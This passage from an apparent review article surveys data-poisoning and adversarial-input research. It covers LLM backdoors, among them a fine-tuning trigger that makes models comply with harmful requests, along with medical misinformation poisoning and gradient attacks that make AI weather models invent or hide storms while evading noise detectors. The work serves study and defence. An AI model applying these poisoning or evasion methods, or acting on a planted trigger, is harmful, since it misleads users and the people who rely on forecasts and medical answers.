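For continuous measurements, the attacker swaps the *y* values of two records, *i* and *j*. This changes the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, by (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ)/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. Swapping the values at the ends of the ten-year series is an example.

Mohus and colleagues also tested whether image generators would reproduce a false association. They replaced images in a collection of celebrity photographs so that men nearly always had high cheekbones and women nearly always did not. In pictures from generators trained on the altered collection, the correlation between being male and having high cheekbones rose from −0.135 to 0.440 for one generator and from −0.063 to 0.161 for another. The share of pictures with each feature did not change significantly. Mohus and colleagues describe the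 image quality as comparable, though the standard quality score for one generator changed by a statistically significant amount.

That attack replaced 58% of the training images, far more than most outsiders could replace. With another pair of features, the effect became significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data. Attacks on continuous features, the average colours of a picture, gave weaker and less consistent results. Large image collections are therefore fairly hard to poison this way. Small scientific tables are easier to poison, because 20% of the hospital records is only 40 days. Mohus and colleagues leave experiments on tabular data to future work, but the proof applies to any table, and an analyst who computes the correlation directly can be misled without a generative model.

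Mohus and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a defender to know the correct association for every pair of variables. Computing the associations is easy enough for many tables, since 100 variables make only 4,950 pairs, but it is much harder to know which correlations the clean data would have had. Mohus and colleagues suggest flagging unusually strong associations and then altering the data to make the flagged pairs independent. In science, an unexpectedly strong association may be a discovery, which this change would remove from the data.

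### How damage grows with the share of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a language model's overall quality falls as the poisoned share of its training data, *ε*, grows. They trained poisoned and clean models that were otherwise alike, then compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *Cε*ᵃ, where *C* and the exponent *a* depended on the model's size and training time.

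Surprisingly, the exponent *a* was not a whole number. In a smooth model, poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. The loss is at a minimum at the best clean parameters, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance. This gives *a* = 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that an exponent that is not a whole number requires something less smooth.

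They propose that rare, extreme examples are responsible. Suppose a learner cuts off all values above some limit *τ* to protect against poison. A low limit removes genuine extremes and causes an error of about *τ*^(−*β*), while a high limit lets the poison cause an error of about *ετ*^*γ*, where *β* and *γ* describe how quickly each error changes with the limit. The two errors are equal at the best compromise, and the damage grows as *ε*^(2*β*/(*β*+*γ*)). If *β* and *γ* are both 1, the damage is proportional to *ε* rather than *ε*², which means 100 times as much damage with 1% poison and similar constants.

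This explanation is still a hypothesis for language models, but the trade-off is familiar in environmental data. A rainfall model must learn from a few enormous storms, and a rule that discards every suspicious extreme will also discard some of those storms.

### The 250-document backdoor

Backdoors, by contrast, require a nearly constant number of poisoned documents across model sizes, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, as is normal. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through that text.

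Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a fixed string of characters called the trigger, and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or word fragments). The documents were meant to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the perplexity of the text after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already makes text noticeably worse. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherently. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well in both. If this pattern continues, large models are easier targets, because their developers collect more text from more places while the attacker still needs about the same number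 of documents.

Souly and colleagues found similar results with other backdoors. They resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They also planted a trigger during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. This trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

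Clean data can help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied models that learn hidden traits from lists of numbers written by another model. Fine-tuning on 10,000 poisoned examples raised the models' preference for owls only if those examples contained a trigger name and the researchers had mixed in clean ones. The number of poisoned examples needed also varies widely, so 250 is not a universal threshold. In a related experiment, the trait was answering in German whenever the name Michael appeared. A small Google model did not learn the trait from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but with 30,000 it answered in German 34% to 46% of the time.

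### Why a false belief is harder to plant

The gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model a false claim about a well-known subject, such as that a useless drug cures malaria. The gibberish trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so no clean document contradicts them, whereas many would contradict the claim about malaria. Suppose a model simply learned how often each continuation follows a phrase. After 250 poisoned documents, it would always follow the trigger with gibberish, however much other text it had been trained on. But if 250 documents contained the false claim about malaria and 25,000 contained the true one, it would produce the false claim about 1% of the time. Real models are more complicated, but the amount of contradicting text still matters. This also suggests that obscure topics, which only a handful of documents cover, are more vulnerable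 than famous ones.

A gibberish backdoor is also a very simple behaviour, since the model only has to produce nonsense when it sees one string. A false scientific belief is useful to an attacker only if it appears in answers to ordinary questions, worded in many ways, and influences the model's conclusions. It must also survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test more complex behaviours or whether the backdoor survives realistic later training.

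Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make language models prefer one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna for vaccines. They mixed short invented exchanges into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then measured how often a model gave a sentence favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped.

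The poison shifted this preference by 3 to 21 percentage points in the newly trained models. When it made up 0.001% of the tokens, the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens. This agrees with the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share. But after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, only 0.9 to 3.3 points remained in the two largest models. When the poison looked like ordinary text, without labels marking the question and the answer, no preference remained in the largest model.

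At the lowest poisoning rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens and developed a mild preference that mostly disappeared after instruction tuning. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained a similar amount of text, about 420,000 tokens, but produced a reliable backdoor. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but the difference in effect is large.

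### When a model repeats a falsehood but does not use it

A model may repeat a false fact without basing its decisions on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per targeted country. In direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

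Tian and Rizoiu next made the models use the false claim indirectly. In a game with eight cities, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four. A fixed rule then picked the city that best matched the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models given the same amount of training on true statements. A tester who asked only for the capital of France would have greatly overestimated how far the falsehood had spread.

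Counting how often a model repeats a planted claim can miss part of the damage. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct decisions fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while the share choosing the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Many of the new errors were cities that appeared in neither the true nor the false statement. Some of the answers fitted the true capital and others fitted the false one, and together they pointed to a third city.

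Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from a model trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the questions did not mention arson.

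Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183. Others gave different figures, including 13 arrests, but repeated the false story. A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text used the correct number, 24, but the wording "arrests for arson", the model made the false claim in 58.3% of its answers. When the text used 183 but described the charges correctly, the model never made the false claim. Searching a scientific assistant's answers for a known false figure is therefore not enough, because the assistant can repeat the false account of the cause without that figure.

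Correcting the facts may not fully repair a model. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on text in which the false capitals had replaced the true ones, then trained them further on the truth. The corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but won the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models with the same extra training won 88.4% of the time. When the original training text had included both the true and false statements, the corrected models still won 82.7% of the time. These tests used a single model and few runs, so the size of the effect may differ in other models, but the results are a good reason to test a repaired model on tasks as well as facts.

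### Medical misinformation

The best-known test on scientific content is in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They replaced part of the text with false medical articles written by an existing language model. They then trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters and had people review hundreds of passages the models wrote about medical topics.

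Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful passages more common. For vaccines, Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the finding that one million false tokens out of 100 billion led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The false tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate. The increase is modest, and the attack took eight times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor, but it needed no trigger, so an ordinary patient who asked about vaccines could receive a harmful answer.

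The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical models, including questions from medical licensing exams, questions about research abstracts, and tests of general language ability. The poison affected only certain topics, so it had little effect on overall scores. The English test set of MedQA, one of the exam benchmarks, has 1,273 questions. If ten of them dealt with a poisoned topic and the model got every one wrong, its score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also don't test how a model writes free text, which is where the reviewers found the harm.

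Since the benchmarks were no help, Alber and colleagues built a filter for the models' answers. It relies on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of statements in the form "drug, treats, disease". According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the filter works in stages:

- GPT-4, a general language model, extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each as a concept, a relation and a second concept.
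- A smaller model trained on medical searches matches these to the graph's own terms, so that a synonym does not count as an error.
- The filter looks for the claim among 416,302 relations between 21,706 concepts, and treats a claim that is missing as potentially harmful.

The filter caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flagged passages that are harmful, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. If harmful answers are rarer in daily use than in the test, false alarms will make up a larger share of the flagged passages. Another drawback for research is that a newly discovered treatment will be missing from the graph, just as a false one is.

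The filter also depends on the graph being right. A program had built this graph from papers and abstracts in PubMed, the US index of biomedical research. Yang, Xu and colleagues had already shown how to exploit such a process in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024). They picked a drug to promote and a disease it supposedly treats, then had a language model write a convincing research abstract linking the two. They added the false abstract to more than 3.8 million real papers and built a knowledge graph from the whole collection. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs tested, a single false abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 candidates for the disease to the top ten.

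That experiment was a simulation, and it attacked a different graph from the one in the filter. A real attacker would have to get the abstract into a collection that graph builders use. Peer review makes this harder, but preprints are an easier route. The attack is still a serious objection to using the filter as a final authority, because if a false relation enters the graph, the filter will accept a harmful answer that agrees with it. A model and a filter built from the same literature can share the same error, as can weather models trained on one reanalysis. A graph that required several independent papers for each relation would be safer against a single false abstract, but it would leave out more recent findings.

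For medical tools that search for documents before they answer, the article *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers instructions hidden in those documents to be often more pressing than poisoned training data. That seems reasonable for a hospital that buys a finished model, since an attacker can plant a document today but would have to wait for the next round of training to poison the model.

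### Models that predict numbers

Most of this evidence comes from text and pictures. The effects of poisoning on a chatbot may not carry over to weather, pollution and climate models, which produce numbers. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. They attacked world models, which predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A robot can use such a model to test plans before it moves.

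The attacker in their study may change only a limited share of the records used for fine-tuning. In each of these, the attacker replaces the recorded next state and leaves everything else alone. The attacker looks for a learned model that minimises

*J* + *λL*,

where *J* is the reward that the robot really earns when it plans with the model, *L* is the model's prediction error, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The ideal result is a model whose predictions are nearly right but lead to bad decisions.

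Hu and colleagues make the two-level problem manageable by splitting it. They first search for a harmful model that still predicts well. Then they adjust the false records until a training step on the poisoned data moves the parameters in the same direction as a step towards the harmful model. The attacker can then design the poison without retraining the victim model for every possible dataset. A further term keeps each false record about as far from the model's prediction as genuine records usually are.

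The attack greatly reduced performance across various simulated control tasks. Checks for unusually large errors and for slow drift missed the false records, and a training method meant to exclude suspicious records did not stop the attack. In the main experiments, however, the attacker knew the model's architecture, initial parameters and training loss. The defences were standard and had not been adapted to this attack, so a better-informed defender might do better.

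Hu and colleagues worked outside climate science, but their models resemble climate emulators, which are fast models trained to imitate slow, physics-based climate simulations. Both predict the next state from the current one and then use their own output as the next input, so small errors can accumulate. A bias of 0.001 °C per simulated day would add up to 3.65 °C in ten years if nothing in the model corrected it, and a test of one-day predictions would hardly detect it.

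There are also reasons to expect emulators to be more resistant to poisoning. The damage in the control tasks arose when a planner acted on the model's errors, and an emulator has no planner. Its training data often come from the developers' own simulations, so outsiders have fewer chances to change them. Developers can also check whether an emulator obeys physical laws. If it slowly creates energy from nothing, it is faulty even if it scores well on tests.

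Other experiments have planted backdoors in numerical models that forecast traffic, electricity use and conditions on local power grids. Like climate emulators, these models learn from long series of measurements, but they do not simulate decades of climate. Together, these studies make it plausible that an attacker could poison an emulator. They do not show how many records the attacker would have to change, or whether the false trend would pass the checks that climate scientists already run.

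## Altered observations in AI weather forecasting

Every AI weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, so an attacker can alter the forecast by changing that estimate, without touching the model or its training data. Since 2025, several research teams have done this to AI weather models in simulation. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) knew of no such attack outside theoretical settings when they wrote *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper by the technology company Eviden for ECMWF.

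### From scattered readings to a forecast

Data assimilation fills the forecast grid by weighing a short forecast against new observations, according to how accurate each usually is. For one temperature at one grid point, the best estimate is the *x* that minimises

(*x* − *b*)²/*σ*_b² + (*x* − *y*)²/*σ*_o²,

where *b* is the short forecast's value, *y* is the observation, and *σ*_b and *σ*_o are the typical errors of the two. The solution is

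*x* = *b* + *K*(*y* − *b*), with *K* = *σ*_b²/(*σ*_b² + *σ*_o²).

Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, which meteorologists call the background error, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. Then *K* is 0.2 and the estimate is 10.4 °C. Someone who raises the reading by 0.5 °C raises the estimate by only 0.1 °C.

Real systems estimate millions of values together. A satellite measures radiation, not temperature, so the software calculates the radiation the satellite should have detected and adjusts the grid to reduce the mismatch. One reading therefore shifts many neighbouring values, and often several variables. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, also fits observations over a period and produces an estimate called the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the analysis as the starting point of the next forecast.

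Google's GenCast works from two of these states, the latest and the one 12 hours earlier. Comparing them shows how a storm is moving as well as where it is. GenCast is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It begins with random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the two known states, until it has a plausible atmosphere for 12 hours ahead. It then treats this prediction as the latest state and repeats the process for the next 12 hours. GenCast produces an ensemble of forecasts by starting from different noise each time, and the spread of the ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

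### The models in daily use

ECMWF runs its own AI models alongside its physics-based model. AIFS Single, which makes one forecast, and AIFS ENS, which makes an ensemble, both entered service in 2025. ECMWF introduced the current versions on 12 May 2026 and stopped its experimental runs of outside models such as GraphCast, FourCastNet and Aurora at the same time.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three AI-based systems in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). AIGFS produces a single forecast, AIGEFS produces an ensemble, and HGEFS combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that this combination consistently outperforms either set alone. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In 2026, it added a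 Google DeepMind model to some of its blended forecasts of storm track and intensity, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, is more cautious. According to its *Exploring future forecasting*, physics-based models still underpin its forecasts and severe weather warnings, and it uses Google's WeatherNext 3 only in experiments.

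ECMWF and NOAA use AI ensembles other than GenCast. ECMWF's AIFS ENS runs its network once per forecast step, unlike a diffusion model such as GenCast, which needs many runs. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, published by ECMWF, notes that Nvidia and Google DeepMind have adopted the same training approach for newer models. An attack designed for GenCast would need some redesign to work on the ECMWF and NOAA ensembles, but it might become simpler, because much of the difficulty of attacking GenCast comes from diffusion.

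### How the attack on GenCast works

With GenCast's published parameters and some control over one satellite's data, the attacker that Imgrund and colleagues imagine looks for the changes that minimise

*A*(*f*(*X*ₜ + *δ*ₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *δ*ₜ₋₁)).

Here *X*ₜ and *X*ₜ₋₁ are the two input states, *δ*ₜ and *δ*ₜ₋₁ are the changes to them, and *f* is GenCast's forecast for the chosen time. *A* is a score that is low when the forecast is what the attacker wants. To make GenCast forecast a false gale in London, for example, the attacker sets *A* to the negative of the lowest wind speed in a box around the city, so that minimising *A* raises the wind speed everywhere in the box.

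The changes to each variable must average zero over the grid, and their standard deviation must not exceed *ε*. Within those limits, the attack improves the changes over 50 rounds using the gradient of *A*, which gives the effect of each input value on the score.

The gradient is the hardest part to compute because a two-day GenCast forecast takes four 12-hour steps, each with 40 rounds of noise removal, and an exact calculation would have to work backwards through all 160 runs of the network. The model's randomness is another obstacle, because a change to the observations that works with one draw of starting noise may fail with the next.

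Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 runs in each step with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, which reduced the total from 160 to eight. Altered inputs can reshape the forecast weather while the noise level is high but can only adjust details once it is low, so the attack has to work through both stages. It uses new random noise in every round, which favours changes that work regardless of the noise. When the researchers went back to the cruder single-run approximation, the attack lost 28% of its effect on temperature, 41% on wind and 66% on rain. Two older attacks, designed for image generators and robot controllers respectively, never produced extreme wind or rain on average.

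### False storms and hidden ones

For the main test, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Suez, Leipzig and Los Angeles. For each place, they chose a random time in 2022 and altered the ERA5 states from two days before that time. An event counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold based on the top 1% of past departures.

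On average, the attack needed noise of about 0.08% to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. At the maximum of 0.25%, it raised the forecast 12-hour average wind by 30.7 m/s, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. The attack needed somewhat more noise in places far from the equator, but less than the maximum even in the most resistant ones.

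The largest changes are the least useful to an attacker, since any meteorologist would be suspicious of a forecast that made a city 25 °C warmer than expected. It is more worrying that so little noise is needed to produce a merely extreme forecast. However, the thresholds for extremes are global averages, so a departure that counts as extreme may be fairly ordinary for some of the cities. The test also used a one-degree grid, with points up to 111 km apart, while NOAA's AI ensembles use a quarter-degree grid.

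Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real disasters by altering the data from two and a half days before each peak:

- **Cyclone Amphan, 2020.** GenCast had correctly predicted heavy rain around the Bay of Bengal. After the attack, the forecast showed no rain in the target region. The storm appeared to rain itself out over the ocean and weaken before landfall, which is a believable sequence.
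- **The European heat wave of 2006.** The attack targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the extreme heat disappeared from neighbouring areas as well. It went too far, predicting 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a specific temperature instead of the lowest possible one.
- **Hurricane Katrina, 2005.** The attack lowered the predicted wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The predicted landfall moved to the new point. The centre of low pressure moved with it, although the attack had targeted only the wind.

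The false forecasts in the Amphan and Katrina cases were consistent across variables or over time. GenCast has learned how storms behave, so it produces a plausible forecast that fits the attacker's change. Forecasters who check for physically absurd maps may therefore find none.

### What "0.1% of the measurements" means

According to the paper's abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. Most readers would take this to be the share of input values that the attack changes. One input state contains more than 5 million values at 65,160 grid points, so 0.1% would be roughly 5,000 values.

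The attack can slightly alter every value, because its two limits restrict the average and spread of the changes over the whole grid but not how many values change. The percentages in the results are noise levels measured against the background error, and the figure of 0.1% appears to restate them as a share of the data. The results therefore support a claim about tiny changes almost everywhere, but they do not show that an attacker could succeed by changing one value in a thousand.

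Imgrund and colleagues limit the attacker's added noise to 0.25% of the background error. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's assimilation, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Observation error is usually larger than background error, and they chose the lower percentage to be conservative. If the background error is 1 °C, the limit is 0.0025 °C. Their phrase "increase in noise" could also mean that the total noise grows by 0.25%. Independent errors add as squares, so the attacker could then add noise of about 7% of the background error, or 0.07 °C, because √(1 + 0.07²) is about 1.0025. Both amounts are far smaller than ordinary forecast errors.

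The distinction affects who could carry out the attack. An attacker who needed to change only 5,000 values might manage it with a few compromised stations. Making small changes over the whole globe requires a data source with global coverage, such as polar-orbiting satellites, which pass over each grid point about twice a day.

### Why a test for extra noise fails

Could a forecasting centre notice the added noise? Imgrund and colleagues tried a chi-square test under theoretically ideal conditions for the defender. A test of this kind checks whether a set of errors is more spread out than normal. The defender divides each error *e*ᵢ by its usual size *σ*, squares the results and adds them up:

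*Q* = Σ (*e*ᵢ/*σ*)².

For *n* independent errors that follow a normal distribution, *Q* averages *n* and typically varies by √(2*n*). One variable on the one-degree grid has 65,160 values, so *Q* should be about 65,160, give or take 361. Added noise of 0.25% of the background error raises *Q* by less than 1. On the generous reading, it raises *Q* by about 330, which is within the typical variation.

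The detection rates for the three target variables were 3.07%, 2.96% and 0.20%. A test with a 3% false alarm rate on clean inputs would catch 3% of attacks by chance.

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that detection is unlikely to work in practice, but this test cannot establish that because it measures only the overall spread, which the attack was designed to keep small. A defender could also use the published model to check whether the differences between the short forecast and the analysis line up with the patterns to which the model is most sensitive, which random errors would rarely do.

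Some evidence supports designing detectors with the attack in mind. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes Cyc-Attack, which alters a model's forecast maps so that cyclone-tracking software draws a false path. A detector that took account of the attack raised the detection rate from 30% to 80% in one case and from 10% to 70% in another, with no false alarms observed. Cyc-Attack also had trouble moving the predicted path far from the original. These results concern altered forecasts rather than altered inputs, and an attacker who knew about the detector might adapt to it.

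### FABLE and WAAPO

Two other attacks show that the weakness is not peculiar to diffusion models, although both have less impressive results than their descriptions suggest.

In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) attacked two smaller models. CLCRN forecast daily temperature or rainfall at 1,320 points in North America, and a simplified version of Nvidia's FourCastNet forecast a single variable at 2,048 points worldwide. The researchers tried to move the forecast for a chosen place to a chosen value, such as 9 to 10 °C above the original, without changing the forecast elsewhere.

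FABLE uses a wavelet transform to split the input into broad patterns and fine detail. In its simplest form, the transform replaces two neighbouring values with their average and their difference. For example, changing temperatures of 15 and 17 °C to 14.9 and 17.1 °C alters the difference but leaves the average at 16 °C. FABLE makes most of its changes to the fine detail. Deng and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption and with equal limits on both kinds of change, altering the detail disturbs the correlation between successive values no more, in the worst case, than altering the averages does.

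This made the changes hard to see but weakened the attack. For global temperature, FABLE changed the inputs by an average of roughly 0.2 °C, less than half as much as its closest rival, a simpler gradient attack called ALA, but its error at the target was almost five times as large. For rainfall in North America, FABLE's forecasts were no closer to the target than those from random noise. FABLE disturbed the rest of the map less than other attacks did on three of the four datasets, but ALA did better for global temperature, although Deng and colleagues write that FABLE's advantage was consistent.

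They also tried three standard anomaly detectors. One, based on principal components (the main patterns of variation in the data), caught 7% of FABLE's inputs. Another, an isolation forest, caught 95%, but about a third of the inputs it flagged were clean. In daily forecasting, where nearly every input is clean, almost all of its alarms would be false.

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents WAAPO, an attack on a version of FourCastNet that uses 20 variables on a quarter-degree grid. The attack tries to make a one-day forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. In one test, the attacker can change only the temperature near the ground, and in another, only that temperature within a patch over South America. Penalties discourage abrupt jumps and unrealistic values. The temperature-only attack came close to its target. The regional attack changed the forecast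 within the patch but did not reproduce the intended temperatures, possibly because the model dilutes the change by mixing in information from neighbouring areas.

Arif and colleagues call the changes imperceptible because they are smaller than random noise that hardly affects FourCastNet. The temperature-only change was 0.565 times the size of that noise, and the regional change was 0.105 times. The comparison is misleading because the noise is spread over all 20 variables, while the attack puts its entire change into one. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the model's scaled units, so by the paper's formula the typical temperature change was 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations. Global temperatures in the ERA5 data that Deng and colleagues used have a standard deviation of about 21 °C, so the temperature change would be around 16 °C. The same calculation gives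 about 12 °C within the South American patch. Changes of that size would be very hard to pass off as measurement noise.

| Attack | Target model | Goal | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast attack (Imgrund and colleagues) | GenCast on a one-degree grid | Invent or hide an extreme event in a chosen place | Zero average; noise up to 0.25% of the background error | Extreme wind, heat and rain on average, all below the limit |
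| FABLE (Deng and colleagues) | CLCRN and a single-variable FourCastNet | Set a chosen value in a chosen place and preserve the rest | At most 2.5 standard deviations per value; changes mainly in fine detail | Inputs closest to the originals, but less accurate at the target than the best rival |
| WAAPO (Arif and colleagues) | FourCastNet with 20 variables | Make a one-day forecast resemble day five | One variable, optionally in one region; smooth changes | Close match for global temperature, poor match for the region |

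### From the grid to a real satellite

Only the GenCast attack combines large effects with changes that could plausibly pass as noise. Its biggest weakness as a practical threat is that Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, not the satellite readings that assimilation uses to produce it.

The study cautiously limits the attacker to less than an average satellite's influence and requires the changes to average zero. These limits address the size of the changes but not their pattern. In assimilation, one reading changes neighbouring points and related variables together, in proportions set by the software. The simulated attacker could choose millions of changes separately, which a satellite operator could not do. Some of the patterns a satellite can produce might still be harmful, but finding out would require running altered readings through a real assimilation system.

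The need for white-box access is a smaller obstacle. Mahendran and colleagues agree with Imgrund and colleagues that an attacker could realistically have it, and ECMWF regularly releases its models. NOAA's AIGFS is a partial exception, because NOAA made it by further training a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). An attacker with only the original model would have to hope that the same changes also worked on AIGFS.

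Timing is a harder problem because the attacker must prepare the changes before the two input states exist. Imgrund and colleagues reply that the attacker can predict those states from earlier ones. But the background error, the gap between a short forecast and the final analysis, is 400 times the maximum noise, or about 14 times on the generous reading. The changes would have to work even though the attacker's estimate of the atmosphere was wrong by far more than the size of the changes.

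An attacker must also sustain the false forecast through updates. Forecasting centres start new forecasts several times a day from fresh observations, so a storm invented by a single alteration could disappear in the next run. The attackers that Imgrund and colleagues consider include a satellite's own operator and someone who has broken into its control centre. Both might keep their access for days, but they would still have to make each false forecast agree with the last. Inconsistencies would be somewhat harder to notice because individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, as Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP. His forecasters have learned from this to blend several models rather than rely on one.

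Arif and colleagues point to a September 2014 attack on NOAA that compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite image feeds. Outsiders have therefore reached systems close to the data, but there is no sign that these attackers altered any measurements. Falsifying a feed would be much harder to notice than interrupting it.

### Physics-based forecasts as a cross-check

A centre that runs both an AI model and a physics-based model can compare their forecasts. This can help even if both start from the same altered analysis, because the changes are tailored to the AI model and should affect the physics-based one about as much as ordinary noise would. A hurricane that appears only in the AI forecast would deserve a closer look.

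Physics-based models are harder to attack than neural networks, which are built to supply gradients. Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on traditional models possible in principle but infeasible because of the cost and time. This may slightly overstate the difficulty, because ECMWF's 4D-Var already uses derivatives of a simplified version of its physics-based model, which would give an attacker with enough computing power a starting point. The attack would still be much slower and less exact than one on a neural network.

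Imgrund and colleagues argue that comparing AI forecasts with physics-based ones would miss hidden storms. Unlike a forecast of a hurricane, a forecast of ordinary weather gives people no reason to check it. If a forecaster does compare the two and finds a storm only in the physics-based forecast, they still have to decide which forecast is wrong. GenCast outperforms ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme events, so the forecaster could reasonably believe the AI model. The comparison becomes a weaker safeguard as AI models improve, unless the forecasting centre treats every large disagreement as a possible fault.

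NOAA's hybrid ensemble makes disagreements between AI and physics-based forecasts easier to see. Suppose an attack removed a hurricane from all 31 AI forecasts while all 31 physics-based ones still showed it. The combined ensemble would give the storm a 50% chance, and its members would split neatly into two groups, which natural uncertainty rarely produces. The attack would also have to work from many slightly different starting states. But a user who received only the average of the 62 forecasts would see a weaker storm and not the split.

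### How forecasters have responded

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. ECMWF and NOAA still had AI models in operation within months of the recommendation, but they kept their physics-based models running, so the two kinds of forecast can still be checked against each other.

Mahendran and colleagues, whose reviewers included two ECMWF staff, recommend several partial defences: securing satellite data and computing centres, testing whether the inputs have drifted from their usual distribution, comparing stations with their surroundings, and hiring teams to attack the system and find its weaknesses before real attackers do. They concede that a careful attack may evade monitoring, but monitoring still limits what an attacker can do. They are wary of adversarial training, in which developers train a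 model on altered inputs so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Small differences in the atmosphere can determine whether a storm forms, so a model that ignored all of them would forecast badly.

They also suggest combining several models, since the same altered observations may not distort every model's forecast. This should help most when the models are very different, such as an AI model and a physics-based one, and less when all of them were trained on ERA5.

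Newer systems may remove the step that converts satellite readings into a gridded analysis before forecasting. ECMWF has spent the past year building AI-DOP, a real-time prototype that forecasts directly from observations. It reads the latest 30 hours of data in five six-hour blocks and runs every day in two versions, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. WeatherNext 3 also takes in live satellite data. An attacker could directly calculate how each satellite reading affects such a model's forecast, and no physics-based short forecast would dilute the false values. ECMWF lists real-time quality control of observations among the challenges.

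Forecasting directly from observations could also help a defender. Mahendran and colleagues note that a direct model's forecasts could be explained in terms of the observations themselves, while a conventional AI model's forecasts can be explained only in terms of values on the grid. If a predicted hurricane depended almost entirely on one satellite, an analyst could discover this and rerun the forecast without that satellite's data.

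## Altered satellite images

Models turn satellite images into maps of forests, crops, fires and storm damage. Someone who wants to falsify a map can alter the ground being photographed, the radio signal the satellite sends down, the archived image, or the file a user gives to the model. Most of the research is on the last of these.

### From pixels to a map

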